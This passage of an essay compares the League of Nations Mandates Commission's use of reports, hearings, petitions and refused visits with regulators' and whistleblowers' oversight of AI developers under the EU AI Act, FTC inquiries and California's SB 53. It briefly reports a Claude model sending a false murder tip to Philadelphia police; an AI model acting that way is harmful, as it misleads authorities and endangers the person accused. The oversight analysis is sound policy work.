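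Some of the most useful answers came during the hearing on the ordinary annual report. Lugard had found a passage allowing magistrates to send a first offender to work for a private employer instead of to prison. Herbst confirmed this and added that farmers often waited outside the courthouse to hire those convicted. The government had put the rule in its report, but the members learned how it worked only because Lugard asked.

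Herbst also contradicted himself. The three men who ran the inquiry had recommended a stronger department for African affairs. Herbst dismissed this because they had come from South Africa without knowing the territory, and said that a civil service commission had seen no need for more staff. When Van Rees pointed out that this commission had also come from South Africa, Herbst answered that it had dealt only with office work. A week later he told the members that South Africa had no men more competent than the three who ran the inquiry.

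### The verdict and the reply

By then, Herbst had realised that the Commission might condemn Hofmeyr. He asked to speak again, and on 7 August he argued that the Commission was there to help administrators, not to criticise them. He wanted it to announce that it could reach no conclusion that session, and warned that no Administrator with any self-respect could stay in his post after being censured. Theodoli thanked him, and the members went back to their draft.

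The members then discovered a weakness in their procedure when Orts, who had quoted Herbst in the draft, checked the final minutes and found that Herbst and Walton had corrected the passages he relied on. The members agreed that a witness could revise the record of his words but should not alter it completely. They then softened their own text, changing "asserting" to "giving to understand" where it described Herbst's claim that the inquiry had been badly conducted.

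The members also disagreed about whether they could reach a verdict. Alfredo Freire d'Andrade, the Portuguese member, objected that the Commission was calling the evidence inadequate and passing judgment anyway. Orts replied that the available evidence allowed a judgment with reservations. Theodoli thought the draft too mild. He wanted the Commission to state that the African population's interests came before the settlers', which Orts said went beyond the text of the Covenant. Theodoli then gave up the chair for the rest of the session, pleading fatigue, and left a statement accusing the administration of governing by force in the colonists' interests.

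According to Gordon, the majority found that distrust between Africans and settlers had been the main cause of the rising. They thought that Hofmeyr had exaggerated the danger, that he could have prevented the rising by acting in time, and that he had put it down with "excessive severity". They also criticised him for leading the troops himself, because people should have been able to appeal to him, as the highest authority in the territory, against the soldiers' conduct.

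Walton used his right to comment to attack the findings as the work of "inexperienced persons", although the commission included a former governor-general of Nigeria. He wrote that the findings would anger the settlers and make the Africans harder to govern, and that South Africans had been studying the problem for generations. The commission had heard only one side at the hearing, so South Africa could always answer that anyone who had been there would have judged differently.

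### Hofmeyr in Geneva

The next summer, South Africa sent Hofmeyr himself. He brought the official in charge of African affairs, several maps and a couple of photograph albums. Gordon writes that Hofmeyr charmed the members with exaggerated courtesy. When they complained that his annual report was too short, he said his government had told him to keep it brief to avoid wasting their time.

The members had good reasons to want to question an administrator in person. Walton had spent much of the previous year's hearing explaining that he had no instructions, and a man who ran the territory could answer from his own knowledge. But they were so pleased with Hofmeyr, whom the Commission had condemned a year earlier, that they praised South Africa for being the first power to send its Administrator. In their report for 1924 they described the "eminent advantages" of hearing the people personally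 responsible for a territory, and in August the Council asked the other governments to do the same.

Many governments did as the Council asked. The high commissioners for Syria, Iraq and Palestine came to Geneva, as did the governor of Tanganyika, the commissioner for the French Cameroons and district officers from Togoland. Every later Administrator of South West Africa appeared at least once. The League of Nations study describes the results as the "happiest" and says that the officials came to understand the spirit of the Commission's observations. It is less clear that the Commission's members became better at finding things out. The new witnesses were better informed, but they had also made the decisions under discussion and had reason to defend them, as France's de Caix did in 1926.

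### When questions worked

The Bondelzwarts hearing produced as much as it did because the members already had a critical report to question the witnesses about. At the same session they considered a rising in Ruanda-Urundi that Belgium had put down with armed force, but for this they had only the Belgian annual report. The League of Nations report records that the Belgian representative's statements "reassured" the Commission, which asked for more detail if anything similar happened again.

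Questions also worked better when they concerned a fixed text. In 1922 South Africa passed a law that transferred South West Africa's railways and harbours to its own government "in full dominium" (full ownership). The members thought the railways and harbours belonged to the territory. Taylor's Cape Town master's thesis, *The Union Government's Treatment of the South-West African Mandate* (1944), traces the answers they received. In 1923 Walton told them that the railways formed part of South Africa's own system. In 1925 another representative said that South Africa could not claim full ownership, and the prime minister wrote that its ownership would end if the mandate did. The members accepted this reading but wanted the law to match it. After further reminders, South Africa amended the law in 1930. This took seven years, but anyone could read the law to see whether its wording had changed.

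Numbers were harder to settle when the government had not counted. At the 1926 hearing on Palestine, the members asked how many Orthodox Jews rejected the elected Jewish council. A protest signed by 7,000 heads of families implied about 35,000 people, while Symes thought the number was nearer 3,000 but admitted he had no exact figures. Rappard then asked how many synagogues each side had, since someone could count those without taking either party's word. Symes said he would try to find out.

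The representatives did not testify under oath, and the Commission could neither order a government to produce a document nor punish a false answer. The main consequence of a bad answer was embarrassment, which depended on someone reading the minutes.

### Requests for information from AI developers

The EU has given its AI Office a much stronger power. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission, which the office is part of, can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to judge whether the provider is obeying the law. The request must state its purpose, specify the information wanted, and set a deadline. The panel of independent scientists that advises the office can also ask the Commission to make a request when the panel needs information for its own work.

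Before sending a formal request, the AI Office may discuss the matter with the developer in what the Act calls a structured dialogue. This is the step most like a hearing in Geneva, and it has similar advantages. The office can find out which records exist and avoid asking for the wrong ones, and developers may speak more openly before lawyers start drafting replies. Unlike the questioners in Geneva, the AI Office can follow the dialogue with a binding request.

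The Act also rules out the answer that Walton gave. The company's legally authorised representatives must supply the information, and if its lawyers reply for it, the company remains fully responsible for any errors. An incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer can bring a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under a separate article, if a developer whose model poses a systemic risk offers commitments during a dialogue about safeguards, the EU's executive can make them binding, whereas the Mandates Commission could only record that a representative had made a promise.

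These enforcement powers began to apply on 2 August 2026. There is no well-known case of the AI Office using Article 91 so far, but the Act does not require it to announce its requests, so it could be questioning developers without the public knowing. The League's questioning was more open, since it published the minutes and anyone could see what a government had said. Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to hand over sensitive material, but it also means that an engineer who would know that an answer is wrong may never see it.

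The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has confirmed that it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an inquiry it began in summer 2026, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that October, it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). The agency said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

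The FTC is relying on its long-standing power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices, not on a law about AI. It can take testimony under oath and ask a court to enforce its demands. Its rules also address witnesses who have no instructions. When the agency demands testimony from a company as a whole, the company must choose people to speak for it, and their answers bind it. They must testify to what the company knows or could reasonably find out.

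Because deception is one of the FTC's main concerns, its investigators can compare what a company told the public with what the company's documents show. Developers publish safety frameworks and system cards, which contain many statements that investigators can check. But the law is less suited to dangers that involve no customer and no public claim. For example, it would be harder to accuse a company of deception if it had said nothing about how it uses a model internally.

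Even with these powers, a supervisor needs to ask questions whose answers someone can check. Herbst could say that the relief for the Bondelzwarts was sufficient, and the members had no way to show otherwise. But he could not easily deny that the telegram asking for aeroplanes had gone out before the fighting, because the order of events was on record. Similarly, a developer can simply say yes when a regulator asks whether it detects its models' unintended actions promptly. If the regulator instead asks on what date staff first learned of a particular action, and requests the log and messages from that day, the company's own records could contradict its answer.

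The false murder tip that a Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 would suit this kind of question well. The police know when the tip arrived, so investigators can compare Anthropic's account with a record the company did not write. Outsiders have no record of most of what happens inside a developer, so the best evidence there is likely to be what the staff wrote at the time, before they knew a regulator would ask.

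## Petitions from inhabitants and warnings from insiders

The mandatory power wrote the annual report and employed the representative who answered questions about it. Petitioners chose their own subjects, so a community could complain about a court case or a tax that the mandatory power had left out of its report. But the League's rules gave the mandatory power a part in delivering the complaint.

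### The rules of 1923

The Council laid down the procedure for petitions on 31 January 1923, after an argument in the League's Assembly the previous September. An Assembly committee had said it hoped all petitions from inhabitants would go to the mandatory power first. Dantès Bellegarde, Haiti's delegate, objected that this meant asking people to take their grievances to "the very persons of whom they complain". He accepted that the governments had good intentions, but said that a government, like the husband in a play, is always the last to know. He called the right of any British subject to appeal to the King a legal fiction, because the appeal had to pass through a series of officials. In a distant territory, he argued, the petitioner would have to hand his complaint to the local Administrator, and it would probably never reach the League.

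Sir James Allen of New Zealand defended the committee's plan. He thought Samoans would petition honestly if left alone, but that agitators with their own purposes would interfere. He therefore argued that the government had to see each petition before it went to Geneva. Other delegates argued that direct access would undermine the mandatory power's authority. Bellegarde conceded this point and asked for a different procedure, but did not say what it should be.

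The Council adopted the committee's plan for inhabitants but let outsiders write directly to the Commission's chairman. The chairman asked the government to reply only to petitions that deserved attention because of their contents or their author's authority and disinterestedness, and he reported the trivial ones to his colleagues. The League could have handled inhabitants' petitions the same way, receiving them directly and then asking the government to reply. This would have met Allen's concern, since the government would still have had its say before the Commission reached a view, but it would not have protected the government's prestige, which was the other reason for the rule.

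A petition also had to be receivable, meaning that it passed the admission rules and the Commission could examine its merits. The League of Nations study of 1945 lists the main grounds for rejection:

- the complaint was incompatible with the Covenant or the mandate;
- the petition was anonymous;
- it covered the same ground as a recent petition and added nothing important;
- a court could decide the dispute, or a properly constituted court had already done so.

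The League rejected petitions that objected to the mandate itself, which was often the main grievance. Inhabitants had to show their names to the government running the territory, yet the League also rejected anonymous petitions, which excluded anyone who was afraid to sign.

Bellegarde's fear that petitions would go astray was partly justified. In June 1927 the chairman, Theodoli, said that some petitions were not being allowed to reach Geneva. Answering an MP's question about this, Ormsby-Gore said that one British territory had declined to forward a petition because it concerned a foreign government's conduct before the mandate began, and that London had ordered the local officials to send it on (Hansard, 1927). The officials had in effect decided whether a petition was receivable, which was the Commission's job.

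Petitions could also be slow to arrive. A German land company, the Kaoko Land- und Minengesellschaft, dated its petition about South West Africa 5 March 1926, and the South African government forwarded it on 4 July 1928. According to the Anti-Slavery Society, the administration in Samoa had issued a circular that misled people about their right to petition. The society asked the Commission to have the right explained in a form Samoans would understand.

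### The Bahá'í houses in Baghdad

One petition from Iraq shows how the procedure worked when nearly everything went in the petitioners' favour. The papers are in the League of Nations' *Minutes of the Fourteenth Session* (1928).

The Bahá'í faith began in nineteenth-century Persia. Its founder, Bahá'u'lláh, went into exile in Baghdad in 1852 and lived there for eleven years, and his followers came to regard his houses there as sacred. For safety, he had left them in a disciple's name. When the British mandate seemed to promise religious freedom, the Bahá'ís began repairing the houses for open worship. This angered the neighborhood's largely Shia population, and a Shia religious judge tried to have the occupants evicted. Before the case was decided, King Faisal ordered the eviction himself because he feared a riot. A lower court then rejected the claim against the Bahá'ís, but the government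 would not return the keys. The Court of Appeal ruled against the Bahá'ís, with four Iraqi judges in the majority and the British presiding judge dissenting.

The British asked the Iraqi prime minister to comment on the Bahá'ís' petition, dated 11 September 1928. He replied that the judgment followed Iraqi law, and that the judges came from different religious communities and so could not have acted from prejudice. Britain sent his letter to Geneva on 17 October with the petition and its own memorandum, in which British officials mostly agreed with the petitioners. The officials called the king's order illegal and the final judgment contrary to law, and suspected that politics had influenced the majority.

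On 6 November Orts, the Belgian member, asked the British representative, Bourdillon, what could still be done, since no further appeal was possible. Bourdillon said that Britain had considered three remedies. The first was for the Iraqi state to claim the property on the ground that the registered owner had died without heirs, but an Iraqi lawyer had advised that this would not work. The second relied on a rule of Turkish law that let an occupant buy a site after putting up buildings worth more than the land. The Bahá'ís refused, because buying the houses would mean admitting that they did not already own them. The third was for the government to take over the property for a public purpose, such as a school, and perhaps hand it to the Bahá'ís years later when tempers had cooled. The Iraqi government refused because it expected violence.

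The Commission still had to decide whether it could consider the petition, since the rules excluded appeals from court decisions. Orts argued that this rule assumed a court free from "partiality, servility and sectarianism". Britain's own evidence had shown that this court was not, so the Commission could consider the petition. This was a sensible reading, but the petitioners depended heavily on British support. If Britain had defended the judges, Orts would have had little evidence against them.

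The members then argued over what to ask for. Lugard wanted the Council to tell Iraq that a country capable of "so flagrant a denial of justice" would probably not qualify for League membership, which Iraq badly wanted. Merlin, the French member, said this would make the League "a bargainer and a blackmailer". Theodoli preferred not to demand the return of the houses, so that Iraq could offer the Bahá'ís other property instead. On 12 November they agreed to recommend that Britain "call upon" Iraq to redress the denial of justice without delay. The report that went to the Council recommended only that Britain "make representations".

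The Council adopted the recommendation on 4 March 1929, less than six months after the petition was dated, according to Bahá'í Library Online (1929). But the Bahá'ís never got the houses back. Successive Iraqi governments promised a solution. In 1931 a committee proposed taking over the whole neighbourhood for public improvements, but the plan became public and the government backed down after protests. Iraq joined the League in 1932. The houses remained a Shia religious building until an explosion destroyed them in 2013.

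### How many petitions succeeded

More than 3,000 petitions reached the League, according to one review of Pedersen's history of the Commission, *The Guardians* (2015). In another review, Gallagher (2015) writes that most came from Palestine and that petitions rarely won redress, though she does not say how rarely. The total is a poor guide to the number of separate grievances, because a single incident could prompt a series of telegrams. In autumn 1928, for example, the Commission had to list the communications it had received about one disturbance at the Wailing Wall in Jerusalem.

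The other conclusions from that session show how a petition could fail. The Commission found that a man seeking Iraqi nationality had no case against Britain, and added that settling individual questions of nationality was not its job. It told the Palestine Arab Congress that only the mandatory power could choose a territory's form of government. It regretted the incidents at the Wailing Wall and hoped Britain would calm both sides. More than two and a half years after the Kaoko company wrote its petition, the Spanish member, Palacios, thought the company should be told that the substance of its claim was beyond the Commission's competence.

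### The refusal to hear petitioners

The Commission's members had been discussing since 1923 whether they could hear petitioners in person, and in June 1926 they put the question to the Council. They said that they sometimes could not tell from the papers whether a petition was well founded, and that in such cases a hearing "might appear indispensable". They had recently faced this difficulty with a petition from Palestinian Arabs. They made no firm recommendation because they wanted to know the Council's view first.

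The Council took up the question in September, on the same day as the Commission's new list of questions for annual reports. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that Chamberlain and Briand, the British and French foreign ministers, angrily described what hearings might do in Palestine and in Syria, where France was still fighting a revolt. Van Rees, the Commission's vice-chairman, answered that such criticism could make the Commission's work impossible. The ministers quickly praised the Commission, but he was not pacified. The Council then asked the mandatory powers for their opinions.

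All seven mandatory powers opposed hearings for petitioners. They argued that a petitioner and a government representative would end up disputing in front of the Commission, which would turn it into a court. They also argued that hearings would weaken the authority a government needed to govern, and would help people who preferred disorder to reform. They added that in countries with a formal right of petition, petitioners did not usually have a right to a hearing.

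In the Commons debate of December 1926, recorded in Hansard, a supporter of the British government argued that a hearing would be a prosecution, with the subject as prosecutor and the governor as the accused. He said people in the territories would conclude that real power lay in Geneva. He also imagined a hostile state sending agents and money into a territory to organize petitions.

These worries were reasonable, and governments still have similar ones about foreign money in politics. But the Commission already heard one side in person for hours at a time. Hearing the other side too would not have given its members the power to pass sentence, since they could only advise the Council. The comparison with other countries was also weak, because many of their citizens could vote against a government that ignored a petition.

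In March 1927 the Council decided that there was "no occasion to modify the procedure", and a minister repeated the decision to the Commons that May (Hansard (1927)). The Council's rapporteur said that if the usual means could not supply the necessary information in a particular case, the Council might decide on an exceptional procedure. The members also thought that each of them could meet petitioners privately. The Times correspondent in Geneva had suggested that meeting a single member would be better than a formal hearing, and Benn told the Commons that Lugard agreed.

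### The Samoan petitions of 1928

Fifteen months later the Commission received a petition signed by most of the men in Western Samoa. A movement there called the Mau had resisted New Zealand's Administrator, Major-General Sir George Richardson, since 1926. Samoans complained of taxes and of the deportation of opponents without trial. White residents objected to the ban on alcohol and to the government's monopoly on copra, or dried coconut. Olaf Nelson, a rich merchant of Swedish and Samoan descent, was prominent in the Mau. In 1927 New Zealand sent a Royal Commission, which spent six weeks in Samoa and largely supported Richardson. The government then banished Nelson for five years.

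In his pamphlet *Samoa at Geneva*, Nelson wrote that 7,982 of about 8,500 adult male taxpayers had signed. The Auckland Star's *Samoan Trouble* (1928) gave 7,892, so someone probably swapped two digits. By either count, more than nine in ten had signed. They had also given Nelson a power of attorney to represent them in Geneva.

Their lawyers handed the petition to a government department in Wellington in April 1928. New Zealand forwarded it promptly, and the League had it by 25 May, according to the Evening Post's *Samoan Petition* (1928). The Commission's session opened on 12 June. The members also had petitions from Nelson himself, from the Anti-Slavery Society and from Newton Rowe, a former official in Samoa then living in London.

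The Hawera Star's *Samoan Complaints* (1928) reported that Theodoli opened the session by thanking New Zealand for sending Richardson. The Commission would hear Richardson, the man the Samoans were complaining about, but it refused to hear Nelson, who was also in Geneva with his lawyers and had asked to appear. Rowe's *Samoa Under the Sailing Gods* (1930), a hostile account of New Zealand's rule, says Lugard had already turned Nelson away. He then asked the other members to agree not to see Nelson privately either, but they refused. Two years earlier, Benn had cited Lugard as a supporter of such private interviews.

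In its report, which *Samoa Under the Sailing Gods* reprints, the Commission found that no charge of any importance had been substantiated. It could not "too strongly condemn" Nelson and his associates, who it believed had acted from personal ambition and interest and misled "an impressionable people". It thought Richardson had shown great patience, though perhaps not always enough "psychological insight". It regretted that he had lacked the means to enforce the law, and was glad that his successor now had them.

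According to the Southland Times' *Western Samoa* (1928), some members of the Commission wanted an even shorter report, others wanted to answer the petitions point by point, and the result satisfied neither group. The newspaper also reported that the Commission thought the Royal Commission had already covered the facts of the Samoans' own petition.

The Royal Commission's report was much better evidence than an annual report. Its members had taken evidence in Samoa, and New Zealand sent that evidence to Geneva with their conclusions. But the government under complaint had appointed them, and the Mandates Commission had no findings of its own to compare with theirs. The report's explanation of the signatures, that agitators had misled the population, was also very hard to disprove, because anyone who assumes this can take more signatures as a sign of more agitation. Allen had made the same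 assumption in 1922, before the unrest began.

Nelson complained in *Samoa at Geneva* that New Zealand's two representatives had given evasive answers and made accusations they could not have upheld under cross-examination by someone speaking for the Samoans. He was a partisan witness, and the members had reason to wonder about his motives, since a copra monopoly hurt merchants like him. They could have asked him about his business at a hearing, but they condemned his motives without questioning him, and he could truthfully say that they had refused him the chance to defend his "honour and personal character".

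The Commission had trusted that Samoans would return to their "former attitude of confidence" once they realised that Nelson had misled them, but that confidence did not return. On 28 December 1929 New Zealand police fired on a Mau procession in Apia and killed the movement's leader, Tupua Tamasese Lealofi, and several others. In 1936 a new Labour government in New Zealand recognised the Mau as a legitimate political organisation and let Nelson return. Samoans petitioned again after the war, and the United Nations sent a mission in 1947.

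### What petitioners gained without redress

Petitions had uses even when the Commission rejected them. Gallagher, summarising Pedersen, writes that they brought publicity and mobilised people who had emigrated from the territories. They also created a place to confront imperial rule, which occasionally "altered what the mandatory power not only could ...". The Bahá'ís gained the attention of a world body, although they lost their houses. Letters of thanks reached the Commission from as far away as Japan and Brazil, and the Bahá'í leader welcomed the publicity.

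A receivable petition also made a government put its position in writing. British officials had no reason to publish their view that King Faisal had acted illegally until the petition required them to comment. In *Samoa Under the Sailing Gods*, Rowe explains that he expected New Zealand to set up a Royal Commission, so his petition listed scandals that witnesses could prove and that the inquiry would have to investigate.

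Rowe is the closest to a whistleblower in these cases, but he had left the service and was living in London when he wrote his petition about what he called the inner history of Richardson's administration. The rules made no special provision for officials, so a clerk still working in Apia, like any other inhabitant, would have had to sign his complaint and send it through the government, which was also his employer.

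### Complaints about AI from outside the companies

The people an AI model harms are usually outsiders who know what happened to them but not why. A complaint sent through a chatbot's report button goes to the company that made the chatbot, and the company decides whether to pass it to a regulator. Bellegarde's objection applies here almost unchanged, though users can also complain in other ways.

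California's SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for both developers and the public to report critical safety incidents, so people don't have to go through the company. The office must review developers' reports but is only permitted to review the public's. The law's narrow definition of an incident applies to public reports too, so a report from the Philadelphia police about the false murder tip would probably not have qualified.

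The EU's AI Act gives anyone who believes that someone has broken it the right to complain to a national authority. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, however, and the Act gives the formal right to complain there to "downstream providers", the companies that build products on another company's model. Ordinary users can write to the office but have no equivalent right. Lawmakers probably reasoned that a business customer can document a technical fault better. Theodoli made a similar judgment when he sorted outsiders' letters by their authors' authority.

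People who want compensation have to go to court. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California over the suicide of their sixteen-year-old son, Adam, whose conversations with ChatGPT they had found on his phone. Like the Bahá'ís, they had their own evidence of what had happened. Unlike any petitioner in Geneva, they could also ask a court to order the company to produce its internal documents. But lawsuits are slow and expensive, and they usually require that someone has been harmed. Outsiders cannot sue over a dangerous model that only the company's employees use, because they do not know about it.

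### Protection for staff who warn

A regulator will learn of those dangers early only if the company or its staff report them. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They also objected to agreements that stopped staff from criticising their employers. A month earlier, OpenAI had promised to drop exit terms that threatened the equity of departing employees who criticised it.

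SB 53 addresses part of this complaint. A developer may not punish an employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken, and may not use a contract to prevent such a report. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. The largest developers must also run an internal channel that accepts anonymous reports, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and brief their directors every quarter. From 2027 the state's attorney general must publish a yearly summary of employees' reports, which should give a better idea of how many there are than historians have of how many petitions succeeded.

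The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors, and engineers on other teams who notice a problem, have to rely on more general laws. It also applies only to disclosures made to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

The EU's AI Office opened an online channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports and lets the office reply without learning the sender's name. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. These rules cover contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, but only if the report concerns a breach of the law.

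Both systems improve on the League's rules because staff can go straight to the authorities. California's internal channel resembles petitioning through the mandatory power, but employees can choose whether to use it. When a report accuses a director or officer of wrongdoing, the company does not have to include that person in the quarterly briefing.

### The OpenAI dismissals

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press covered the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and it maintains that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

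The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher could break a rule about sensitive information while telling an evaluator something the evaluator needed to know. To judge the case, an outsider would need to see the messages, the policy, and how the company had treated similar breaches. OpenAI has all of these, and it also conducted the investigation. The researchers are still in a stronger position than Nelson was in 1928, since they can speak publicly and ask a court to examine the company's reasons.

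SB 53 might not help them, however. The law's list of recipients does not include outside evaluators, so it probably would not protect a warning made only to METR, even about a catastrophic danger. Public accounts do not show what the three told METR, or whether they also told a manager, which the law does cover. The gap affects other companies too, because developers now rely on private evaluators for some checks that a government inspector might otherwise do. California could close it by adding those evaluators to the list, provided they had agreed to keep trade secrets.

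## Visits refused, and evaluators inside AI companies

In 1928 the Commission had two opposing accounts of Western Samoa, one from the petitioners and one from New Zealand, and nobody in Apia who could tell it which was right. Its members had argued about whether to send delegations to the territories, but it never sent one to Western Samoa or anywhere else. Some of the members' objections to visits came up again in 2026, when AI developers began to let outside evaluators work in their offices.

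### What the Mandates Section collected

The Mandates Section, an office of the League's Secretariat, collected newspapers, parliamentary debates and studies, which had not passed through a mandatory power. According to the League of Nations study, the Commission had also asked the section to tell the members what people around the world were saying about the mandates.

Parliamentary debates were often good evidence, because an MP could press a minister on a subject that a report to Geneva left out, and the answer went into the official record. In 1927, for example, Ormsby-Gore answered a question about the petition that officials had held back.

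In 1922 the section's director told the Commission's members that his staff chose private documents whose writers seemed sincere, serious and competent. The staff did not judge whether a writer was right or take sides when documents disagreed. Partly for this reason, he insisted that such material could never justify action alone. Newspapers also printed wild claims, as they had about Damascus, and a government could fairly object if the Commission condemned it on a journalist's word.

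Newspaper articles could prompt members of the Permanent Mandates Commission to question a government's representative, but the members had few other ways to check the stories. If he denied one, they had only his word against the newspaper's.

### The proposal to visit Palestine

The League adopted neither of two proposals for getting around this. At its first Assembly, in 1920, Haiti's delegate proposed that each mandatory power send a yearly "mission of control" to its territories, made up as far as possible of members of its own parliament. The mission would question the inhabitants and report to the Council. The British historian Arnold Toynbee discussed a bolder plan, for international inspectors who would answer only to the Commission.

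The Commission's rules neither gave it the power to investigate on the spot nor forbade it to do so. Anker set out two readings in the League of Nations study. The Commission had to advise the Council on everything to do with the mandates, so perhaps it could choose how to inform itself. But the Council had laid down procedures for reports and petitions, and perhaps meant to exclude anything else.

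The question became practical in the autumn of 1925, when the members considered a petition from the executive committee of the Palestine Arab Congress. Palacios, the Spanish member in charge of the petition, thought that Britain's explanations did not give the Commission enough information. The petitioners had suggested a visit, and he proposed that the members consider making one when they and the Council agreed that it was opportune and possible.

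Theodoli, the Italian chairman, was the most favourable to visits. He believed the Commission could ask the Council to send a mission to any territory it needed more information about. He saw no objection in principle to including the Commission's own members, though he wanted to discuss the practicalities. He thought that if the League accepted visits as a general principle, "not necessarily to Palestine", the mandatory powers and the inhabitants would benefit as well as the Commission.

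Van Rees, the Dutch vice-chairman, agreed that the lack of a right to investigate was a weakness and that adding one would in theory be a step forward, but he found the practical arguments mostly against it. He thought an inquiry could not be limited to one point and would spread to the whole of a government's policy. He doubted that any mandatory power would submit to this, especially in a disturbed country, where it would damage the local government's prestige. He also warned against expecting too much from the results.

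The Council had just decided to send commissioners to Greece and Bulgaria, which were in a dispute but not under mandate. Freire d'Andrade, the Portuguese member, argued that it must therefore have the right to send them to a country that a mandatory power governed on the League's behalf.

Rappard, the Swiss member, said that visiting Palestine had entirely changed his point of view. He thought it would be very fortunate if other members could go, but he did not want the Commission as a whole to propose it because he expected "an explosion of feeling".

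Lugard, the British member, called the proposal "quite impracticable". He argued that a visiting committee would become a court of inquiry with the mandatory power as defendant, and that no government could accept that. He also doubted that enough members could make the journey. He allowed an exception for a specific point, such as a disputed frontier or punitive action. Even then, he thought the Council should appoint the investigators, and the Commission should only tell the Council that it thought an inquiry was necessary.

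Lugard had just called inquiries into punitive action possibly desirable. This exception was wider than it may have sounded, because it would have covered an inquiry into the French shelling of Damascus that same month. The members were asking France for a special report on the revolt.

The argument about prestige was stronger against a single visit than against regular ones. If the Commission had gone only to Palestine, and only after Arab leaders complained, many people would have taken the visit as an accusation. They would have had less reason to if it had visited every territory every few years. Theodoli came close to this point when he spoke of a general principle, but the others mostly discussed Palestine. Regular visits began only after 1945, under the United Nations.

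The Commission's members postponed a decision, telling the Council that they had not reached a unanimous view on the petition and doubted that documents were enough. The Council still asked for their best judgment. Undén, the Council's Swedish member, acknowledged that the Commission was working "under certain limitations", but the Council did nothing to remove them. The members took up the petition again in June 1926, without a visit.

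By then the Commission's members had explained why they were reluctant to propose visits. At the Rome session on Syria they wrote that, if supervision were their only task, it would be natural to propose a visit or an on-the-spot inquiry in every difficult case. But they also had to help the mandatory power govern. The governments would very probably have refused to admit them, but the Commission never formally proposed a visit.

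### The missions the Council did send

The Council accepted missions in principle. In September 1924 it sent one to gather facts about the frontier between Iraq and Turkey. In January 1930 it appointed a commission to settle the rights of Jews and Muslims at the Wailing Wall, and in December 1931 another to study the frontier between Iraq and Syria. In December 1936 it sent three observers to the Sanjak of Alexandretta, a district of Syria, and in May 1937 it appointed a commission to organise and supervise elections there.

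In most of these cases, two parties had brought a dispute to the Council and needed someone to settle it. A frontier commission did not judge either government's conduct. The inhabitants of a territory could not obtain a mission this way, because they were not a state and their dispute was with the power that governed them. The observers in Alexandretta came closest to monitoring how a mandatory power ran its territory, but Turkey, a neighbouring state, had an interest in that dispute.

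The Council generally sent these missions without asking the Commission. In October 1932, however, after the investigators had finished their work on the frontier between Syria and Iraq, it asked the members whether the proposed line suited the interests of the two territories. The members in effect declined to answer, replying that they had only the investigators' report to go on and that nothing in it would justify them in saying that the line was against those interests. Italy's representative on the Council defended them, arguing that the investigators had seen the evidence at first hand and should take responsibility for the conclusion. He said that if the Council wanted a definite opinion from the Commission in such cases, it had to put the Commission in a position to give one.

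### Japan's Pacific islands

The lack of visits mattered most where a visitor could have seen the suspected breach. Japan's mandate covered hundreds of small islands north of the equator, in the Marianas, the Carolines and the Marshalls. The charter forbade military and naval bases and fortifications there. The islands lay between Hawaii and the Philippines, which the United States then governed, so American naval officers took a close interest in them.

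Few outsiders could check. Japan controlled most of the shipping, discouraged foreign visitors, and turned down some American requests for naval ships to call.

The Permanent Mandates Commission's *Minutes of the Twenty-First Session* (1931) show how many subjects a hearing had to cover. On the morning of 31 October 1931, the members went through Japan's report for 1930 on its mandated islands in a single meeting. The minutes list fifteen subjects, including a topographical survey, public finances, the fall in population, schools and alcohol, but none of the headings mentions defence.

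From 1932 the members asked about press reports that Japan was building a naval base in the islands. Japan's representative denied it and said that the harbour works at Saipan, the centre of a growing sugar industry, were for trade. The members later asked about the harbour spending in the accounts, which looked high for the amount of cargo the islands handled. Japan again answered that the works served civilian shipping.

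A budget that someone could compare with trade figures was better evidence than a rumour. But a harbour deep enough for a freighter may also suit a warship, so the figures could not show what Japan intended. A visit might not have settled the question either. Historians disagree about when the construction became military, and many date most of the fortification to the last years before the Pacific war, so an inspector who reached Saipan in 1932 might have found a harbour and little else. If Japan was telling the truth, that finding would have helped it, because its denials were hard to believe while the islands were closed.

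In March 1933, after the Assembly rejected its position on Manchuria, Japan announced that it would leave the League. Its membership ended two years later. Japan kept its mandated islands, arguing that the Allied powers, not the League, had granted them. It also kept sending annual reports and representatives to Geneva, and a Japanese member, Sakenobe, stayed on the Commission. The Permanent Mandates Commission's *Minutes of the Thirty-Fourth Session* (1938) list him as rapporteur on several groups of petitions against French rule in Syria, more than three years after Japan had left.

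Japan gave up little by cooperating with the mandates system after it left the League, because it could write a report each year and deny the rumours without letting anyone in. Its continued cooperation can still be seen as a success for the system. In late 1938, after the Council decided that members could apply sanctions against Japan over its war in China, Japan broke off its remaining work with the League and sent no more reports.

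### How evaluators got inside AI companies

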